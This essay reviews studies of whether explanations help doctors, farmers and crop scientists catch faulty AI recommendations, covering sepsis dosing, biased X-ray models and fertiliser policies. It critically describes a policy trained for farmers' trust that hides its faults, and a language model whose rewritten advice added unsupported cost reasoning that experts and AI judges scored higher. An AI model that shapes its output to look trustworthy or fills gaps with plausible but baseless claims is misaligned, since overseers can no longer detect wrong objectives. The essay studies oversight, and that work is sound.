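In 2018, researchers from Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a policy for choosing these doses. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Its developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used more than 40 features of the patient's condition to sort each block into one of 750 states. An action is a dose of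 fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The reward depends on survival, so a death counts against the doses that came before it.

The Iowa program could try any dose in a simulator, but the AI Clinician could learn only from doses that doctors had already given. Its reward was also based on survival alone, so a patient who goes home with permanently damaged kidneys counts the same as one who recovers fully. An intensive-care doctor could raise that objection after reading one sentence about the reward, without seeing any of the recommended doses.

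### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether explaining the AI Clinician's advice changed how much it influenced 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose both doses for the next hour. Doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients, and for the rest they also saw what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information raised or lowered the doses compared with what doctors chose from the clinical data alone.

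| Extra information | Change in fluid (ml/hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice significantly changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient whatever they saw, so they do not seem to have studied the explanations for long. They rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice.

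This result counts against the idea that any explanation makes experts trust advice more. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may have persuaded most of the doctors it could persuade. They also cite an earlier, non-clinical experiment in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor, as would be expected if explanations created unwarranted trust.

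The 2023 experiment used a weak explanation. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the state whose average readings are most similar to the patient's. The explanation listed the patient's five readings that were closest to that average. It therefore explained the choice of state but not the dose, and it did not include survival. A reading could be listed because it was typical of the state, even if it had no bearing on treatment. Several doctors commented that the listed readings seemed physiologically implausible, but the fault they found may have been in the explanation rather than in the policy.

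The experiment also could not show whether doctors caught errors, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. A doctor who moved towards the AI's dose may have made a better decision or a worse one.

### Extreme doses at a simulated bedside

The same group then tested advice that most specialists would consider dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. They first chose their own doses, then saw the AI's doses and four kinds of explanation, and then gave a final prescription. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

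The researchers invented all the advice. It was safe for four of each doctor's patients and unsafe for two. The unsafe advice was to give an extreme dose, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure.

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
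| Average change in fluid (ml/hour) | 40 | 80 |
| Average change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses (17%) go ahead. If we count stopping unsafe advice as a hit and stopping safe advice as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5. They could clearly tell unsafe advice from safe advice, but they rejected more than a quarter of the safe advice.

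Festor and colleagues also report that doctors either stopped the unsafe advice or asked for senior help in 92% of cases. In their summary, they compare this with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% doesn't include requests for help. With those requests included, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how many of the doctors who asked for help also stopped the advice. The doctors were therefore less selective than the comparison suggests.

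Unsafe advice could also affect treatment even when doctors rejected it. They changed their vasopressor doses much more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were so far from their own. The doctors most influenced by the advice tended to ask for a second opinion. In half the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had first decided to stop.

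Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked doctors' eye movements to see whether the explanations helped them reject bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports usable recordings from 19 of the 38 doctors. On average, these doctors fixated on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked at the explanations slightly more with unsafe advice (94 fixations against 75), but the sample was too small to show whether this was more than chance. Festor and colleagues found no sign that doctors went back to the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong.

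Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they gave the doctors little help in telling the two apart. There was also no group without explanations. The 83% therefore measures how well doctors recognise an extreme dose from their own knowledge, and can't show whether explanations help.

General practitioners did worse in a study cited by Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper. Only 10% of the 50 participants correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition. The intensive-care doctors may have done better partly because they were specialists judging extreme errors and had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's.

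### A biased model whose explanation showed the bias

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians explanations that did contain evidence of a fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

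For six of the patients, an AI model also rated how likely each disease was. For three of them, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model had learned to predict patients' age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model associated being overweight with heart failure.

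About half the participants also saw heatmaps (saliency maps laid over the X-rays). For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features, such as bone density or body fat. The clinicians were 73% accurate on two patients they assessed without AI. The table combines this baseline with the changes The Hospitalist reports.

| Model | Accuracy without heatmap (231 clinicians) | Accuracy with heatmap (226 clinicians) |
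|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. The drop in accuracy came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults in the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

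These results do not fit the trust hypothesis well either. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did slightly better with the biased models than those who didn't, but they should have done worse if the heatmaps had mainly made them trust the model. Most of the harm came from the biased predictions themselves, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it.

Of the medical experiments, this one comes closest to testing a wrong objective, because the pneumonia model used age as a poor stand-in for what its users wanted. But to discover this from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, decide that this was not just a quirk of the display, and realise that bone density is a sign of age. A sentence stating that the model gave older patients higher scores would have been much easier to use.

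The trial scored diagnoses, so it can't show how many clinicians recognised the bias. A clinician might have distrusted the heatmap but still felt unsure enough to follow the prediction. The participants were also younger than average and made treatment decisions, and other clinicians might understand such images better.

### When a visible formula hides the mistake

A formula that people can read in full is a clearer explanation than a heatmap, but it can still distract them from an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but all participants saw the same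 apartments and almost all the same predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. That worked for ordinary apartments, but it produced a price that was far too high for a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula, including the amount per bathroom that caused the error, stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

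The formula helped people understand the model, and those who saw the two-feature version were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though following the model would have made them more accurate. Predicting a model's output is therefore a poor test of whether people can tell when to rely on it.

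Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. In their third experiment, participants first estimated every price on their own, and those who then saw the formula corrected the error better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared.

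Both changes would be easy to make in a policy review. Agronomists could write down the plan they expect for a season before seeing the policy's, and developers could mark unusual seasons. The second change only works if somebody already knows which situations are likely to cause trouble.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, consciously or not, whether checking advice is worth the effort. They think earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help.

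In five studies, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", took more effort to follow, and people who received them relied on wrong advice roughly as much as people who received no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

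A simplified version of their argument shows when an explanation should help. Let B be the value of a correct answer, p the chance that the AI is wrong, t the effort of doing the task alone and k the effort of checking the explanation. Assume that checking always reveals an error and leads to the right answer. Accepting the advice is then worth (1 − p)B on average, checking the explanation is worth B − k, and doing the task alone is worth B − t. An explanation changes what people do when:

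**k < pB < t**

The first part of the condition means that checking the explanation is worth the effort, and the second means that doing the whole task is not, so people without an explanation would accept the advice. With p at 0.2 and a bonus of 50 cents, pB is 10 cents. In an easy maze, t is below that, so people find the exit themselves and the explanation adds nothing. With written directions, k is too high for checking to be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would help in medium mazes too, but it did not.

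*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A maze is unusually easy to check, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A heatmap centred on the lungs does not prove that a patient has pneumonia. The clinician still has to read the X-ray, so k is hardly lower than t.

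The same argument is a problem for explanations of learned policies, because a decision tree makes it easy to check a policy's doses but not its objective.

Some favourable results also come from studies in which all the AI's advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), one such study, found that explanations made clinicians more accurate. But anything that made them agree with the AI more often, including blind trust, would have done the same.

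### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical studies mostly agree with the older ones about explanations that justify the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of 51 papers as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. Another of the eight found that counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than other explanations did, but its 118 participants were not experts.

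Explanations that argue against the AI's answer have produced better results. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 patients each, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. For each patient, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated how much they trusted the AI.

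When doctors first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the AI give reasons against its diagnosis when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. Across the doctors' task and a science quiz for laypeople, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause before they answered also reduced overreliance.

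These results show that written explanations can make doctors more selective about which advice they follow when the content and timing of the explanations suit the situation. However, each group had only 20 doctors, and they learned the right answer within moments of each decision. A doctor treating sepsis rarely finds out whether another dose would have worked better, and a farmer waits months for a harvest that depends partly on the weather. Without quick feedback, people have less chance to adjust their trust to the quality of the advice.

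An argument against the advice also requires information that the system may not have. In a diagnosis task, the system can list symptoms that point to another disease. But if the developers of a fertiliser policy forgot to include labour in the reward, an argument built from that reward would omit labour too.

Another alternative to justifying an answer is to give people the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 laypeople decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or to do more research. They could open the documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly named these as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who also had a written explanation opened the documents less often. Those who trusted the AI more used the explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more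 on the documents. For a policy, the equivalent evidence would be its results, such as yields, costs and leaching in each season.

### A wrong dose and a wrong objective

In the experiments with wrong advice, people judged one recommendation at a time. That is a good test of whether a doctor can protect a patient from a dangerous dose. But a wrong objective may shift many recommendations slightly in the same direction without producing any dangerous doses, so that each one looks reasonable.

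The eye-tracking study shows how much room there is for such a shift. Before seeing any advice, the doctors' fluid doses differed from the group's average for the same patient by 217 ml an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 205. This corresponds to a typical spread of about 300 ml an hour around the average:

**√(217² + 205²) ≈ 300**

Suppose a policy gives every patient 50 ml an hour too much fluid because its reward leaves out some harm from the excess. That adds up to 1.2 litres a day, but the hourly excess is only a sixth of the ordinary spread between doctors' doses for any one patient, so no doctor could reasonably object to it.

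A reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing many doses. If a reviewer compares the policy's dose with one doctor's dose for each of 100 patients, chance alone would typically move the average difference by about 300/√100 = 30 ml an hour, so a shift of 50 would be suggestive. With 400 patients, the chance variation falls to 15, and the same shift would be clear. This assumes that the doctors' differences are independent across patients.

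Finding a consistent difference does not show whether the policy or the doctors are right. Researchers build policies like the AI Clinician hoping to improve on current practice, so they want some disagreement with doctors. To call the difference an error, a doctor needs a reason, such as a harm that the reward does not count. Neither the dose alone nor the list of five typical readings provided one. Of the four explanations in the simulated ward, the forecast of how the doses would change short-term mortality was closest to the objective, but doctors could not have learned from it that the policy ignored other harms.

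Similarly, a high score from the biased pneumonia model is plausible for one 85-year-old with respiratory failure, because pneumonia is common at that age. A chart of the model's scores against age for several hundred patients would probably have exposed the bias faster than any number of heatmaps, because it would have shown older patients getting high scores whatever the state of their lungs.

Rejecting a piece of bad advice also leaves the policy unchanged. A doctor who rejects an extreme dose protects that patient, but the policy will still advise on the next one, and doctors will continue to accept its small, regular errors. To correct the objective, someone has to report what is wrong with it. These experiments scored doses, rejections and diagnoses, but not such reports.

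Experts have more reason to check a whole policy than a single recommendation. In the cost-benefit argument, B is the value of getting one answer right. For a single patient or field, a busy expert may reasonably decide that the chance of an error does not justify looking for it. But a policy may be used for thousands of patients, so even a small chance of a wrong objective would justify days of an expert's time, provided that the explanation lets the expert check the objective.

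## Farmers and crop scientists shown AI recommendations

A farmer can review a fertiliser plan for a whole season, whereas a doctor at a bedside judges one dose at a time. Wang and colleagues asked farmers in the US Midwest to judge all five Iowa plans before and after an explanation. Two of the plans came from rewards that left out labour, so the survey is a rough test of whether farmers notice a missing cost.

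### Five plans, ranked twice

The largest group of the 71 farmers who took part came from Iowa. Wang and colleagues kept 54 surveys after dropping one from outside the United States and any that were incomplete, had duplicate rankings, or gave the same answer throughout. The farmers' average age was 36.9.

The farmers first saw a chart of the dates and amounts of nitrogen in each plan, without being told whether the plan came from a human expert or an AI system. They ranked the plans from 1 (least preferred) to 5 (most preferred) and rated how likely they were to trust each one, also from 1 to 5. They then read where each plan came from, which costs it took into account, and its results, including yield, labour cost, leaching and net income. After reading this, they ranked and rated the plans again.

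| Plan | Costs in the reward besides nitrogen | Preference before | Preference after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | not learned | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| AI 1 | leaching | 3.11 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 3.13 |
| AI 2 | none | 2.47 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 3.39 |
| AI 3 | leaching, labour | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| AI 4 | labour | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.39 |

AI 4 was narrowly ahead at first and clearly ahead after the explanation, when 44% of farmers ranked it first. AI 1 fell from third place to last.

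### Did farmers notice the missing labour cost?

The four learned plans cover every combination of counting or ignoring labour and leaching. Averaging them in pairs shows how farmers responded to each factor.

| Difference in average preference | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that count labour, minus plans that ignore it | +0.36 | +0.49 | +0.13 |
| Plans that count leaching, minus plans that ignore it | +0.26 | −0.62 | −0.88 |

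Before the explanation, farmers slightly preferred the plans that counted labour. Some of them may have noticed the extra trips, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 in a group of 54. The preference also didn't appear in the most obvious case, AI 1, which makes eight trips across the field. Of the farmers, 20% ranked it first and 20% ranked it last, as expected from random ranking.

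Farmers' preferences changed a great deal when they were told which plans counted leaching, but hardly at all when they were told which plans ignored labour. Chance would typically move these gaps in preference by 0.2 to 0.3 between rounds, so a shift of 0.88 is hard to attribute to chance. The explanation therefore mainly turned farmers against the reward's inclusion of leaching, rather than alerting them to its omission of labour.

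Wang and colleagues report that most farmers worried little about leaching, and that some disliked efforts to reduce it because they expected to lose income. These farmers are the policy's users, so for them the leaching penalty was an error in the objective. People who drink the water downstream might want to keep it.

But in these plans the penalty did farmers almost no harm. AI 3 has a slightly higher net income than AI 4, with fewer trips, less nitrogen and less leaching. Its only disadvantage is that it yields about one bushel less per acre, which the income figure already includes. About three-quarters of the farmers thought two or three applications a season were ideal, and AI 3 is the only plan in that range. Even so, AI 4's lead over AI 3 grew from 0.12 to 0.87 after the explanation. Some farmers seem to have marked AI 3 down for its stated purpose rather than its results.

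The results shown to the farmers also included a doubtful weight. They listed a labour cost of $24 an acre for AI 1's eight trips, or $3 a trip, while Iowa contractors charge more than twice that. None of the comments that Wang and colleagues report questions the figure, but nobody had asked the farmers to look for mistakes, so their silence doesn't show that they would have missed it.

### What changed their minds

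The farmers learned the plans' objectives, results and sources at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Many said they changed their rankings because of net income, and one wrote, "Net income is what matters most to me". But income can't explain the turn against leaching, because the two plans that accounted for leaching earned an average of about $701 an acre and the two that didn't earned about $704, with almost identical yields. The remaining explanations are the stated objective and the leaching figures.

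Learning where the expert plan came from may have raised farmers' trust in it. Trust rose by 0.25, although farmers had just read that the plan earned the least and leached the most. Wang and colleagues attribute the plan's high rating to a general confidence in human expertise. They also say it gained the most trust, but their figures show a slightly larger gain for AI 3 (0.28).

Average trust across all five plans rose only from 3.30 to 3.43, which is little evidence that explanation mainly inflates trust. Trust rose by 0.23 on average for the two plans that counted labour and fell by 0.02 for the two that ignored it. Trust should move this way if explanation helps people see which plans deserve it, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

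The rankings may be unreliable, because before the explanation AI 2 was both the least preferred plan and the most trusted. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust depends on an assessment of the source while preferences depend more on context and feeling, but the farmers didn't yet know the source. Some farmers may have misread the scale, on which 5 rather than 1 meant first choice. If many did so only in the first round, the true shift against leaching would be smaller than 0.88.

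The farmers also divided 100% among four factors, giving an average of 40% to yield, 24% to the amount of fertiliser, 19% to the number of applications and 17% to environmental impact. Suppose we score each factor from 0 for the worst of the five plans to 1 for the best, treating less fertiliser, fewer trips and less leaching as better. With the farmers' weights, AI 4 comes first with 0.81 and AI 1 second with 0.75, yet the farmers ranked AI 1 last. This scoring exaggerates the tiny differences in yield, but it shows that a reward built from weights people state in a survey could favour the eight-trip plan that the same people reject when they see it.

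A cleaner experiment would randomly assign farmers to see the objectives, the results, both or neither, and would name the same source for every plan. Researchers would also ask each farmer what, if anything, the plan failed to account for.

### A formula for farmers' trust

Wang and colleagues next used the answers to build a trust score, so that they could train a policy to raise it. They adopted a model from research on organisations in which trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity:

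**Trust = ability × benevolence × integrity**

**Ability = (Y / 8,649) × 1/cosh(0.1 × (N − 196)) × 0.5/|F − 2.5| × (E + 1)/(F + 1)**

**Benevolence = exp(−((L − 0.14) / 0.1)²)**

As in the reward, Y is the yield, N the nitrogen applied, L the leaching and F the number of applications. E is the number of applications in April and May, the months most farmers preferred. The figure of 8,649 kg per hectare is the average US maize yield in 1999. Cosh equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions, so the score drops if a plan uses more or less nitrogen than the customary 196 kg. The term with 2.5 equals 1 for two or three applications and 1/3 for one or four.

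The policy trained with this score produces a plan that yields 9,245 kg. It applies 190 kg of nitrogen in two doses, both in April or May, and leaches 0.12 kg. Its trust score is 0.867 (1.069 × 0.844 × 1 × 1 × 0.961). Wang and colleagues report a trust score of 0.0002 for AI 1, though the printed formula gives about 0.007.

The benevolence term is highest when leaching is 0.14 kg per hectare, the amount under AI 4, because that was the farmers' favourite plan. Wang and colleagues reason that lower leaching may suggest the system puts the environment ahead of farmers' needs. A plan that leached nothing would therefore get only about a seventh of the maximum, and a policy could gain trust by polluting more. The survey doesn't show that farmers want any leaching, since they may have liked AI 4 for other reasons. The term would be practically zero for every plan at the losses of around 35 kg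 that researchers have measured in Iowa fields.

Wang and colleagues always set integrity to 1, whatever an explanation reveals. They assume that an independent group with a strong reputation developed the system and explained its decisions clearly, and that farmers would then trust its integrity fully.

The scores of the four AI plans roughly follow the order of farmers' trust ratings, but this is not an independent check because Wang and colleagues built the scoring formula from the same survey. The formula gives the expert plan only 0.01, although farmers trusted that plan most after the explanation. AI 1 scores close to zero, although 37% of farmers rated their trust in it at 4 or 5.

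### Training a policy to be trusted

The program learned a range of policies that balanced the farm reward and the trust score differently. Wang and colleagues considered only the policies that no other policy beat on both measures, and chose one by weighting the two equally.

The practical reason for training for trust is that advice does no good if farmers ignore it. Farmers' habits can also contain information that a reward lacks. The farm reward ignored labour, but the farmers' preference for two or three applications accounted for its cost. The trust-trained plan scores $16 a hectare less than AI 1 on that reward, but it needs two trips instead of eight. At $3 an acre per trip, the six saved trips are worth about $44 a hectare, which leaves the farmer about $28 a hectare better off.

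The test with 5°C of warming showed that habits are a worse guide when conditions change. Wang and colleagues also retrained both policies for five other versions of the 1999 weather.

| Simulated weather | Nitrogen with trust score (kg/ha) | Nitrogen without (kg/ha) | Farm reward given up ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 190 | 180 | 16 |
| 1°C hotter | 190 | 160 | 45 |
| 2°C hotter | 190 | 120 | 76 |
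| 5°C hotter | 190 | 60 | 189 |
| 20% less rain | 190 | 160 | 46 |
| 40% less rain | 190 | 140 | 10 |
| 80% less rain | 190 | 100 | 167 |

The policy with the trust score applied 190 kg every time. In the hottest case both policies made three trips, so there were no labour savings to offset the loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their trust model works poorly in extreme weather because the survey asked only about normal conditions. They recommend a new survey of more than 200 farmers.

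Training a policy to raise farmers' trust would be a problem even in normal weather. Farmers' distrust is useful because it can be a sign of a wrong objective, and this training removes the features that make them suspicious, whether or not it removes the underlying fault. Suppose farmers object to 80% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones, because faulty plans tend to have odd dates or amounts. Their sensitivity (d′) to the difference is then about 1.7. If training makes every plan look customary and farmers now object to 20% of both kinds, d′ falls to zero. Farmers would accept more plans, but their acceptance would no longer help distinguish sound plans from faulty ones.

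Both effects appear in the simulations. In 1999 weather, the trust score removed six trips, which were both a real fault and a reason for suspicion. In the severe drought, it produced a plan with a familiar amount of nitrogen in two doses, and hid that the crop was too small to need that nitrogen.

Developers could get much of the benefit by asking farmers why they prefer two or three applications in spring and adding those reasons to the reward as costs. Trust would stay out of training, so it could still serve as a test. Some sound plans might then go unused because they look unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues didn't show the trust-trained plan to farmers, so its high score remains a prediction.

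### Reluctance to take advice from AI

Other studies of AI advice in farming have mostly measured attitudes, such as how much people would pay for the advice. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (*Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, 2025) looked for algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice even when an algorithm performs better. In autumn 2024 they surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungal disease.

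Each farmer made three hypothetical choices between a human adviser and an AI tool, using a slider to show how much more they would pay for one than the other. Each option had a success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%, defined as the share of past cases in which following the advice had produced a better economic result than the farmer's usual management. Both options used the same input data and had the same waiting time.

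In preliminary results, farmers who were more anxious about AI were willing to pay less for an AI tool at any given difference in performance between it and a human adviser. Even farmers without this anxiety were rather sceptical. A later version of the study, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), estimated that for most farmers an AI tool would have to outperform a human adviser by 11–30% to be worth as much, or cost 21–56% less if it performed equally well.

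The first of these ranges is mostly an extrapolation, because no AI tool in the choices was more than ten percentage points better than the adviser. It may also be unattainable. If an adviser is right 90% of the time and the figures are relative, a tool that is 11% better would be right 99.9% of the time, and one that is 30% better is impossible.

The experiment measured how these farmers reacted to the source of the advice. They saw no actual recommendations and were not asked to find faults. Someone who distrusts all AI advice has a lower criterion for rejecting plans, but is no better at telling faulty plans from sound ones (d′).

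Some of the reluctance may still be reasonable. Massfeller and colleagues suggest that farmers may fear a tool ignores the peculiarities of their land or long-term risks. The first would often be a model error, and the second could be an objective error. But these possible explanations come from other research, and the survey didn't test them. Most of the farmers also reported good experiences with their human adviser and rather bad ones with older software, so their caution may come from experience rather than prejudice.

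In her dissertation, *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology*, Maßfeller (2026) proposes social learning as a remedy. Among 313 German sugar beet farmers, those who saw a new technology in many nearby fields and talked to many of its users were the most likely to adopt it. Farmers could see a poor harvest or too many trips in their neighbours' fields, but not a slow loss of nitrate or a risk that takes ten years to appear.

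### What advisers and farmers want from a tool

Crop advisers resemble the domain experts who might review a policy more than most farmers do. According to the University of Vermont, more than 2,000 advisers in North America took part in a choice experiment led by Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech. They evaluated AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. Researchers can use such choices to work out how much each feature matters to people.

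Cost and control over data were among the strongest influences. Advisers also preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over highly accurate ones that required a lot of data from the farm. That preference could make errors in the objective more likely, because satellite data can't provide facts such as the cost of a trip or the state of a farm's drains.

Advisers in the experiment wanted to be able to adjust a tool to local conditions, check its recommendations in the field and edit them, though they weren't asked to find faults in any tool. Developers could collect such edits and look for a pattern to help them correct the objective.

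*Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Science Societies, 2024) describes a survey of 312 maize and soybean farmers in South Dakota. The farmers rated their agreement with statements about the cost, security and difficulty of decision support systems and their confidence in them. One statement was that they still needed to check a system's recommendations in the field. The researchers counted agreement as a sign of low confidence and a possible barrier to adoption, but it is a good sign for anyone hoping that experts will catch errors.

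The researchers sorted the farmers into four groups. The largest group (70%) was concerned about security, knowledge and cost, and somewhat less about confidence. Another 22% were highly concerned about all four. About 6% felt they knew enough about the systems but worried about security, and 2% had few concerns. Again, nobody asked the farmers to find a fault, and the statements were about systems in general. A farmer could worry about all four and still accept a plan that leaves out a cost.

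Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, asked 40 German dairy farmers how much explanation they wanted. The farmers read made-up assessments about feeding, breeding and health, such as a warning that a cow had an udder infection. For each assessment, they chose among five explanations that varied in detail. The researchers grouped the answers into five types of user and interviewed eight of the farmers.

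About 37% of the farmers belonged to the two types that wanted detailed technical explanations, and 17.5% belonged to a type that wanted very little explanation. Another quarter wanted explanations only where they felt unsure. The composite portrait of this last type is a 62-year-old with 20 years of experience who knows his feeding routine well and doesn't want a system to explain it to him.

This is a problem for relying on experts as a safeguard. An experienced farmer is most likely to spot a bad feeding policy, but if he skips explanations about feeding, he will read mainly about subjects he knows less well. The study is small, and it can't show how experienced farmers would behave if asked to review a policy, because all the assessments were hypothetical and the farmers chose how much to read rather than judging whether the advice was right.

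### Crop scientists and eleven versions of the same advice

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts rate explanations of a model that predicts rice yields. They trained the model on three years of data from 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan, and calculated Shapley values for its features. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, turned a chart of these values into advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for new analyses, received the results and rewrote the advice.

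Twelve crop scientists with doctorates scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which round each came from. The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten.

The early gain came largely from more precise advice. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods. After three rounds, the advice specified a water depth of 3–5 cm in cool periods and protective measures if daily highs stayed below 22°C for more than five days. Such figures make advice easier to follow, but they may be wrong. The data covered only three growing seasons on one farm, which is little evidence for a temperature threshold, and nobody tested the advice in a field.

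The experts marked the later versions down for being long, impractical and less credible as crop science, so they were not simply rewarding more elaborate explanations. Scores for the treatment of costs, however, rose steadily and were highest after seven and eight rounds, at 4.67. The data contained no prices, wages or other economic information, so the language model had added the economic reasoning itself.

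The underlying model predicted only yield, so advice based on it lacked information about costs, much as AI 1's reward left out labour. The omission was visible in the first version. The later versions obscured it with plausible discussion of returns on investment, and the experts rated them higher for it.

The experts may have noticed that the advice's figures had no basis in the data, since they had a list of the model's inputs and none of them concerned money. But the scoring guide had them rate whether the advice addressed costs and farmers' budgets, not whether its figures were supported, so they could score it well while doubting the figures. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't ask the experts to identify unsupported claims, and the scores for each criterion gave them no way to report any.

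Fourteen language models scored the same versions 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the experts did on every criterion, but ranked the rounds in a broadly similar order. Their scores for costs also rose, reaching 6.93 out of 7 after nine rounds. Screening the explanations with AI judges before experts saw them would therefore not have caught this problem, because the judges gave the same unsupported reasoning even higher scores.

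## Cases in which reading a model exposed a fault

The best evidence that explanation can expose a wrong objective comes from published cases in which people read a model or policy, found a fault and often corrected it. What each case shows depends on who found the fault, how they confirmed it, and whether the fault was in the objective.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk.

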